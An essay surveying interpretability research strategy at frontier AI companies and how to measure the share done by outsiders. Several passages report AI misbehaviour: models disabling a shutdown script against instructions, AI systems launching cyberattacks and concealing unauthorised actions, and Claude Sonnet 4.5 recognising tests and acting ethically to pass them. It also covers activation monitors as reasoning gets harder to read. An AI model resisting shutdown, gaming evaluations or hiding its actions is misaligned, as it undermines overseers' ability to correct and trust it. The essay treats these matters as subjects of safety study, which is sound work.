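Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced the first change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. (Engels had co-led the MIT study of SAE probes before joining the company.) The team now starts from a problem that could affect whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, turns out well. It then looks for a "proxy task", a test on current models that would show progress on that problem. For example, if the problem is how to catch a model that secretly works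 against its developers, a suitable proxy task is a game in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it.

The team regretted how it had studied sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had tried to improve their reconstruction scores, although nobody could say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. It learned much more from practical tests. Looking back over the field, Nanda and colleagues saw several useful applications of partial understanding but thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still far from achievable.

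They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, a model was given a series of maths problems and told that the computer would shut it down before it finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team wanted to know whether this was really misaligned behaviour. Methods that examine activations were expensive to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, even for Google's own staff, so the researchers read its written reasoning instead. Gemini seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said that shutdown came first, it always complied. Anyone who can prompt a closed model and see its reasoning could do an experiment like this.

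One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton having to predict how mechanics would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they want part of the field to keep doing it. But they think it already attracts too many researchers, because people enjoy it.

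### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced the second change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Over the previous year, Anthropic's team had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that developers may become less able to catch bad behaviour by reading what a model writes, including its step-by-step reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants monitors that read a model's activations directly.

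Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have already aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Interpretability can help investigators learn what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led it to act that way. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report on recent cybersecurity incidents and another, from October 2026, on unintended actions during tests and internal use. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

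According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's group explores a puzzling behaviour freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, while Nanda's team prefers to choose a task early. Nanda's team considers Lindsey's group unusually good at free exploration but doesn't expect most researchers to be able to copy it.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

Security incidents also seem to have drawn OpenAI towards interpretability. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI staff had spent the summer trying to understand security breaches its AI had caused inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times that summer with Goodfire, which Anthropic backs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that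 Goodfire turned down a sale because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. Cammarata thinks researchers can mostly read neurons directly, without using sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping concepts.

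Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Engineers later improved the design of such networks to help the deeper layers learn. When Cammarata applied those improvements to InceptionV1 without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. On this account, most neurons that still seem to mix unrelated concepts started with one concept and came to detect others linked to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

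For language models, Cammarata's estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B:

| Neurons in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
| --- | --- |
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Strictly, the shares refer to "neuron poles", which presumably means that positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata found similar results in Kimi K3, a far larger model. The figures depend on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The essay is explicitly a working hypothesis and comes from a company that sells interpretability tools.

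If the hypothesis is right, outside researchers could study a new model's neurons on the day it is released, without waiting for Google or Alibaba to train dictionaries for it.

### Who still does the basic science

Cammarata's essay attempts the kind of full understanding that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made less central. It comes from outside the frontier developers, at Goodfire, a start-up that OpenAI considered buying. After a sale, any count comparing company and outside research would have listed Goodfire's papers as company work, even though the same people wrote them.

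Anthropic also still does basic science. Lindsey's update lists the basic science of how models think and generalise among the team's current directions. The Jacobian lens, with its claims about a global workspace inside Claude, appeared in July 2026, during the year the team was changing its priorities.

Anthropic also continues to develop the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens averages over text positions, some of which add mostly noise. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate average for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. Kola Ayonrinde led the project through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The team released the code, with a demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model.

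In the summary of their post, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind call on more researchers in academia as well as industry to take the pragmatic approach, rather than proposing to divide the work with universities. They add that the approach may suit outsiders especially well, because simple methods need less computing power. If academics take this advice, universities will also do less basic science.

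They haven't all been persuaded. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, held at a 2026 conference, partly around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The previous workshop in the series drew more than 600 people.

The outside share of basic-science papers could also rise simply because companies publish less. Suppose outsiders write 80 of 100 such papers in one year and companies write the other 20. If companies then write only 10 the next year while outsiders still write 80, the outside share rises to 89%. The research would also have lost some of the people best equipped to test its conclusions on the strongest models.

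### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The evidence is stronger for the other possibility, that important safety work now requires inside access. Nanda and colleagues' main example of pragmatic interpretability is a 2025 Anthropic audit.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations. This weakened the awareness, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

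The true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 8%. The steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the model may still have behaved better than usual some of the time. Changing the activations might also have affected its behaviour in other ways. But the audit showed that a score of 0% was no reason for confidence. Sparse autoencoders did not beat plain steering on this task, despite the work researchers had put into them.

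Someone outside Anthropic would lack most of what the audit required:

| What the audit required | What an outsider has |
| --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5's activations, to find the direction and subtract it | Only the text that the model returns |
| The model before its release, when a bad result could still change Anthropic's plans | The model after its release |
| Anthropic's tests, and earlier models' results on them | Whatever Anthropic has published |

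An outsider would also need the model's training data and checkpoints to find out how it learned to recognise tests. Investigating a real incident requires still more, including records of what the model did and the instructions it had at the time.

An outsider could try the same steering method on an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5, which also seems to recognise some tests. That would help check the method, but it couldn't show how often Claude misbehaves.

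Outsiders can answer some questions about training records without a frontier company's help. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used Ai2's fully open training process to study preference training, which teaches a model from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader improvements. This is the kind of root-cause research Lindsey describes, and it used only public materials, though Ai2 was promoting its own models in the report. Outsiders can't do the same tracing for a product that millions of people use.

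### Outsiders whom OpenAI has let in

Companies can also give selected outsiders inside access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz reports that their staff will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with employees.

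A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training.

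OpenAI keeps some control over what the public learns. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

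None of the four is a university. The pilot shows that outsiders can do this kind of research when a company agrees, but a doctoral student still has no way to test a good idea on GPT-6 Astra.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models in December 2026 are some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's rankings on 3 December. Few university groups could host a model of that class themselves, and the models they can run are further behind. The programmer Simon Willison runs Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop, where it takes up 17 GB. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026), he says it feels close to the leading closed models of 2025. His impression, though not a measurement, suggests a gap of about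 a year.

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones, so outsiders can study many of the abilities that recent closed models have. The gap is wider between outsiders and company staff, who can also study unreleased models. Apollo's pilot, for example, includes some of OpenAI's.

Whether the gap matters also depends on how far findings transfer from one model to another. Cammarata's essay gives evidence both for and against such transfer. According to the essay, researchers drew mistaken conclusions about neural networks in general from oddities of InceptionV1's design. Two studies of language models in 2023 then seemed to confirm that neurons were hard to interpret. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, only about 1.7% of neurons could be interpreted. If about 90%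 of Qwen3-32B's neurons have one main job, those conclusions didn't carry over to modern models. But the tools have also improved since 2023, so differences between the models may explain only part of the change.

However, Cammarata found similar results in Qwen3-32B and the much larger Kimi K3. Modern open-weight models may therefore resemble each other more than any of them resembles GPT-2. Nanda and colleagues worry that researchers who study GPT-2 small may only discover quirks of that model, so they expect a better justification for such projects. They think studies of models very unlike future systems are usually more useful as evidence about which methods work than for their specific findings.

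Nobody outside the companies can check directly whether Cammarata's results hold for Claude or GPT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) regrets this but expects at least some of the work to transfer. That seems reasonable for broad claims about how models represent concepts, since Anthropic's Dallas result has been replicated on Gemma and its Jacobian lens on Qwen.

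Findings about how often a model does something are much less likely to transfer. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from the same company, yet Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Measuring how often Kimi hides its reasoning would therefore reveal little about Astra.

### AI systems as research labour

AI systems now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

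The agents had to change the models' behaviour, which is easier to score than an explanation of it. Interpretability has fewer reliable measures, as Chanin's tests of autoencoder benchmarks showed, and an agent that optimises a poor measure would produce bad research faster. Agents should be more useful where an explanation leads to a prediction they can test, such as that switching off a certain neuron will remove a certain word. Cammarata proposes to test explanations of neurons by running experiments on this scale.

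In a second study from November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab gave language models the weights themselves to read. They trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, then pasted each network's weights into a prompt as plain numbers and asked which game the network had learned. GPT-6 Astra could tell without running any code.

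In another experiment, Astra had to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. It could run code but could not train the model. Astra found a fault that made the model repeat itself endlessly, and corrected it by changing about 130,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Willison summarises two criticisms. Matthew Honnibal called the paper misleading because it conflates reading weights unaided with analysing them by running code. Sean Goedecke pointed out that Astra fixed the Qwen model by the same steps a human researcher would take. Both are good objections to the idea that language models have a special ability to read weights. But an understaffed university group would be happy with an assistant that works the way a human researcher does.

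Willison then repeated the game experiment on a laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B. It identified Pac-Man in 46 minutes, Breakout in 52 and Pong in 65, and was still working on Freeway when he published. The prompts were identical apart from the weights, so Qwen must have used the weights to reach its three different answers. Someone guessing at random among the four games would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right. But these were single runs on tiny networks, and a network the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B is far too large to paste into a prompt.

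### Who can afford it

Willison's experiment cost almost nothing, but it was slow. At an average of about 55 minutes per answer, 1,000 questions would take the laptop 38 days. The larger Kimi K3.1 Pro, which he used through a paid online service, identified Breakout in under 10 minutes. Someone with a budget could also send it many questions at once.

The cost of a larger project depends mainly on how much work each step takes. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLPs. If an agent could describe and test each neuron for a hypothetical one cent, auditing the whole model would cost about $16,000, which many research grants could cover. At a dollar per neuron, it would cost $1.6 million, about as much as the whole Pythia project. Outsiders can spend less by auditing a sample, as Cammarata did for some of the estimates.

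Frontier developers have a large advantage in using AI models as research assistants. They can run their best models without paying the retail price and use new ones before anyone else. Outsiders have to pay those companies for access to the strongest assistants or use open-weight models that are some months behind. This makes them dependent on the companies in a new way, even when the model they are studying is free.

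Cheap research labour could also increase competition in research on open-weight models. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on small open models, which universities have relied on because they cost little to study. If a company can assign hundreds of agents to such models, free weights will no longer be enough to keep outsiders ahead. A university group would still have an advantage if it had a better question, or one the company had no interest in answering.

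## Counting who does interpretability research

Whether outsiders are ahead today depends partly on what one counts. Several groups have counted papers about interpretability, or about AI safety, the wider field that includes much of it. These counts show very fast growth, but they are much less useful for estimating the share of the field's research done outside the frontier AI companies.

### Growth without a rising share

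Suppose that outsiders and companies each publish 50 interpretability papers in one year. A few years later, outsiders publish 100 and companies publish 150.

| | First year | Later year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside papers | 50 | 100 |
| Company papers | 50 | 150 |
| Outside share | 50% | 40% |

The number of interpretability papers from outside the frontier AI companies has doubled, but their share of the total has fallen because company papers grew faster. A useful count therefore has to cover both groups.

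Most counts of interpretability papers don't separate research done inside the frontier AI companies from research done outside them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, searched the Web of Science database for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks how quickly topics grow at selected venues. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history based on a table of events and publication counts, uses a broader search of preprints that also covers sparse autoencoders and probing.

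| Count | What it covers | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Unboxing the Black Box* | Web of Science, exact phrase | 3 in 2022, 9 in 2023, 23 in 2024 |
| *Topical Phase Transitions* | Three venues | 100 in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth |
| *A genealogy of AI safety* | Preprints, several search terms | About 34 in 2020, 69 in 2021, 657 in 2025 |

The two figures for 2025 differ more than sixfold, presumably because most preprints never appear at those three venues and the searches used different terms. All three counts show rapid growth, but none shows who wrote the papers.

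### Three ways to assign a paper

Even with every author's employer on record, someone has to decide which side a joint paper belongs to. One rule is that any company author makes it a company paper. Another goes by the lead organisation, which usually means the first author's employer. The two rules give different answers for *Do I Know This Entity?*, the Gemma 2 study by two university researchers and two Google DeepMind staff. Fractional counting splits the credit instead:

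credit for an organisation = its authors on the paper / all authors on the paper

Google DeepMind then gets 0.5 of a paper and the two universities share the other 0.5.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has more than 20 authors from universities, nonprofits, start-ups and Google DeepMind. Its contact author was at Apollo Research, one of the evaluators to which OpenAI has since given access. The paper therefore counts as company research if one author's affiliation with a frontier company is enough, but as outside research if papers are classified by lead organisation.

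The choice of counting method can change the result about tenfold. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers nearly 59,000 papers on language processing. Industry's share is 27.65% if it includes every paper with at least one industry author, but 2.68% if it includes only papers written entirely by industry authors. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that most of the joint papers they examined had academic first authors. If the same is true of these papers, counting by lead organisation would probably give a figure nearer the lower one.

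The method can also change the direction of a trend. In this invented example, both years have 100 papers, but in the second year outsiders often collaborate with company staff.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders alone | 80 | 60 |
| Outsiders lead, with company co-authors | 0 | 30 |
| Company alone | 20 | 10 |
| **Company share by any affiliation** | 20% | 40% |
| **Company share by lead organisation** | 20% | 10% |
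| **Company share by fractions, joint papers split equally** | 20% | 25% |

Someone could report that companies had doubled their share or that it had halved, and both statements would be correct.

### Safety papers at three conferences

A public dataset from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Its compilers used a language model to classify each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract. The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety papers and assigned each to one of 17 subfields.

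| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 61 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 83 |

Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers, or 28% of the total. (The preprint count for 2025 is also 657, by coincidence.) In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, the study of how well models withstand deliberate attacks. The conferences probably accepted more interpretability papers than this, because the classifier had a neighbouring category that included explainable AI. It could put a paper there if the paper explained a model without an obvious link to safety.

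The compilers then searched the full text of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. They found a connection for about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers and chose one lead organisation for each. A company counted as the lead only if its own authors led the work, so one Google DeepMind co-author on a university paper didn't make Google DeepMind the lead.

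By this rule, MATS led the most papers with 48, followed by the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. MATS is the training programme whose participants helped Nanda reproduce the Jacobian lens. The companies rank highest when every author's affiliation is counted. OpenAI then appears on 74 papers, Anthropic on 51 and Google DeepMind on 107, of which it led only 42.

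The order of the first three is not very reliable. The compilers applied a looser standard to organisations that weren't companies, and credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored.

The published totals don't break down the 657 interpretability papers by organisation, but they do allow a rough limit on the three companies' share. The companies' totals add up to 232 papers, about 10% of the safety papers with available text. Even if all 232 were about interpretability, which is implausible, the other 425 interpretability papers (65%) would have no author from these companies. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which would lower the figure to about 61%. A clear majority of the interpretability papers in this dataset, and probably a large one, therefore had no author from these companies.

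The pooled figure does not show change over time, and it is weak evidence about earlier years because three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. It is also less impressive than it looks, because universities write most AI papers in general.

The share of safety papers with a link to a listed organisation or funder fell from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954), so most of the growth has come from people outside the established safety organisations. The list includes nonprofits, training programmes and charities as well as companies, and Open Philanthropy alone funded work behind 120 of the papers. The drop therefore doesn't show that the companies' share fell, but the 2026 figure does suggest that the three companies were involved in no more than about 16% of that year's papers.

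The dataset also leaves out workshop papers, preprints that never appeared at these conferences, and work that companies or independent researchers publish only on websites. The list of organisations omits most universities, so a complete breakdown by sector would require going back to the papers.

### Five companies and six universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington) between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out work on safety and reliability.

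| | Universities | Companies | Company share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety papers, whole counts | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety papers, fractional counts | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| All generative AI papers, fractional counts | 3,140 | 1,272 | 29% |

Fractional counting raises the companies' share here because authors from elsewhere contributed more to the university papers than to the company papers. More importantly, the last two rows show that, among these eleven institutions, companies have a larger share of safety research than of generative AI research as a whole. If interpretability followed the same pattern, it would be more concentrated in companies than the average topic, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

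That inference is weak, however. Only one of the eight categories of safety research covers interpretability, and it also covers transparency in general. Companies' largest contributions, by citations, were in alignment and testing, where access to their own models helps most.

The choice of institutions also excludes much of the outside work on open-weight models. Under these rules, Stanford would get credit for AxBench, and MIT and Google DeepMind would share credit for the study of sparse autoencoder probes. The count would leave out the random-network test from Bristol and anything by EleutherAI, Northeastern or an independent researcher. Including these researchers would raise the outside share by an unknown amount.

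Company papers on generative AI received 119,845 citations and university papers 78,858, according to Strauss and colleagues' fractional figures, although the universities wrote more than twice as many papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The gap might be larger, because the dataset lacks the citation count for an OpenAI paper cited about 13,000 times.

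A different citation measure gives a different ranking. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses data up to 2023, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety articles, but Carnegie Mellon ranks first when only highly cited articles count. A single heavily cited paper can dominate a citation total but adds only one to a count of highly cited articles. Neither ranking covers interpretability separately, so they don't show whether researchers outside the frontier companies write its most influential papers.

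### Interpretability at three companies up to 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, treated mechanistic interpretability as a separate category. They collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company.

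They found 80 papers, 19 of them (24%) about mechanistic interpretability. Only human feedback had more, with 31. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic. In one passage, the company's share is 12 of 17, which doesn't match the total of 19. That passage may date from before September 2024, when the researchers fixed a coding error that had excluded some relevant papers.

These figures show how much of the companies' safety research went to interpretability. Calculating the companies' share of all interpretability research would require the same count for everyone else. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability might suit academics particularly well, because it doesn't need the largest models and leads naturally to publishable papers.

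Even as a count of company work, the study has gaps. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* found that about half of the Google DeepMind interpretability papers they checked were missing from the data. One of the researchers replied that most of the missing papers had no link on the company's website and none of the search terms in their titles. Anthropic lists some of its informal *Circuits Updates* as papers, so the study counted them. Companies that label more of their output as papers will therefore seem to do more research.

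Another commenter saw the small total as strong evidence that most safety research happens outside the leading companies, and guessed that outsiders might have written more than 90 papers on unlearning alone. The commenter may well be right about the number of papers, but someone else objected that paper counts are a poor measure of progress.

### Submissions to workshops

Workshops offer more recent evidence because they accept unfinished research. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has taken place three times since 2024. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), by Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, who chaired the workshop's programme, describes how submissions have changed.

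| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submissions | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Share with a single author | about 9% | | 24% |
| Share whose first author led several submissions | about 6% | | 19% |

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended in 2025, the only year with an attendance figure. The chairs' analysis doesn't sort authors by employer.

The number of single-author papers rose from about 13 to about 190, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth. People who work alone are probably more likely to be students or independent researchers than staff at a frontier developer, so the share of submissions from outside those developers may have risen.

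But AI tools have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a paper. Arditi and his co-chairs ran every submission through an AI-text detector and found that single-author papers scored higher than average, as did papers by people who had submitted several. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because the abstracts were incomprehensible or the citations were badly fabricated. Reviewers accepted a much smaller proportion of the heavily AI-written papers than of the others, and the detector flagged little text in over 90% of the papers chosen as spotlights.

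The detector measures style, so a high score doesn't prove the research is bad. But a rise in the outside share of submissions could still come mostly from weak papers. The outside share of accepted or highlighted papers would be more informative.

Adding workshops to conference counts can also count a paper twice. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 welcomed papers that the main conference had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*).

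BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, grew out of academic language research and is older than the mechanistic workshop. Its *Accepted Papers* list has 28 full papers for 2025, but the abstracts don't include the authors' employers. The papers range from a new test for sparse autoencoders to a study of how well language models handle Chinese classifiers, the words that come between a number and a noun. Someone would have to decide which papers count as interpretability before calculating a share.

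Workshops may also attract a different mix of authors. In the study of language-processing papers, workshops and main conferences differed considerably in how many of their papers had industry authors. The gap widened after 2016, mainly because company papers increased sharply at one large conference, EMNLP. Counting workshop papers would therefore probably give a higher outside share than counting main-conference papers.

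### Biases that could create a false trend

An error that stays the same every year distorts the size of the outside share but not whether it is rising or falling. Errors that change over time are more serious, and at least four errors could change in this way.

Companies publish much of their work only on their own sites. OpenAlex, the open database that Strauss and colleagues used for most of their papers, contains nothing by Anthropic, so they had to collect its work separately. A conference count misses Anthropic's influential circuit-tracing papers, which the company published on its own website. Some of its safety work appears only on a separate alignment site, so even a program that reads the company's main research page misses it. Outsiders also publish informally, as nostalgebraist did with the logit lens. But if a company moves its papers from conferences to its website, outsiders'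 share of conference papers rises even though nobody has changed what they study.

Companies may also be publishing less overall. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in the number of generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

Fellowship papers are the hardest to classify. A participant in MATS usually isn't an employee of the company where their mentor works, but the mentor may have chosen the question and supervised the experiments. The conference dataset counts such papers under the programme, even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. If, hypothetically, Google DeepMind staff had mentored half of the 48 MATS papers, counting those papers under the mentors' employer would raise the company's total from 42 to 66 and move it from third place to first.

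Anthropic's own fellowship, which produced the *circuit-tracer* paper at BlackboxNLP in 2025, is closer to company research because Anthropic both supports and mentors the fellows. As such programmes grow, crediting fellows rather than mentors will change the measured trend more.

Researchers also change employers between doing the work and publishing it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a note that an author did the work before joining Anthropic. PolyPythias counts as a company paper under the any-affiliation rule because Hailey Schoelkopf moved from EleutherAI to Anthropic, although Anthropic had no part in training the models. The rule therefore attributes more outside research to companies as they hire more outside researchers.

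The last bias comes from the word "mechanistic". Academics were training probes on language models years before most of the field used that word, and *Unboxing the Black Box* links the growth in its counts since 2020 to the arrival of the term. Suppose that in 2020 companies published 10 interpretability papers and universities published 40, and that all 10 company papers but only 5 university papers used the label. Counting by label gives an outside share of 33%, when the true share is 80%. If everyone uses the label by 2025 and the true share is still 80%, the count will show a rise from 33% to 80% even though the true share did not change.

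This bias makes outsiders appear to be gaining ground, as does the move to publishing on company websites. Changes of employer have the opposite effect if any company affiliation is enough to count a paper as company research. There is no good reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### How to build the missing series

No published series appears to give the outside share of interpretability research by year. Most of the necessary material is public, though, and a small team could build one:

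1. Fix the list of venues for the whole period. It should include the three machine-learning conferences and the main language-processing ones. Preprints and work from company websites and forums should go in separate series, so that a change in publishing habits is visible.
2. Select papers by what they do. The same written definition should apply in every year and include older work on probing. People should check a sample of the language model's decisions, including some of the papers it rejected.
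3. Merge the workshop, preprint and conference versions of each paper.
4. Record every author's employer at the time of the work, using the notes on the paper where necessary. Frontier developers, other companies, start-ups, nonprofits, universities and independents each need their own category.
5. List fellowship papers separately, with the employer of each mentor.
6. Calculate the outside share by any affiliation, by lead organisation and by fractions, with and without start-ups.
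7. Repeat the calculation with citations, counting only those from the first two years after publication so that older papers have no advantage.

The fourth step is the most laborious. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) tried to sort 33,061 AI preprints from 2024 automatically. It classified 15,027 as academic, 1,902 as industry and 6,412 as mixed, but could not classify the other 9,720. The share of purely academic papers could be from 45% to 75%, depending on how many of those 9,720 are academic. The study therefore examined samples of the unresolved papers. In the 2023 sample, 82% were academic, so leaving such papers out would understate the academic share.

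Interpretability is a small enough field that people could do much of this counting by hand. At five minutes per paper, one person could check who wrote the 657 interpretability papers in the conference dataset in about 55 hours. Estimates for the early years would still be very uncertain, because the dataset has only 66 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2021. If a year had 10 interpretability papers, reclassifying one would change the share from outside the frontier companies by 10 percentage points.

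Even a perfect series would leave out some of the companies' influence. A university paper that relies on Google's Gemma models and dictionaries counts entirely as outside research under all three rules. Recording which model and tools each paper used would show how much of the outside share depends on what companies give away.

The team would also need to run the same calculation on all the other papers at the same venues. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that industry's share of papers at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. If the outside share rose by ten points over the same years for both interpretability papers and all other papers, interpretability would be following the general trend at conferences.
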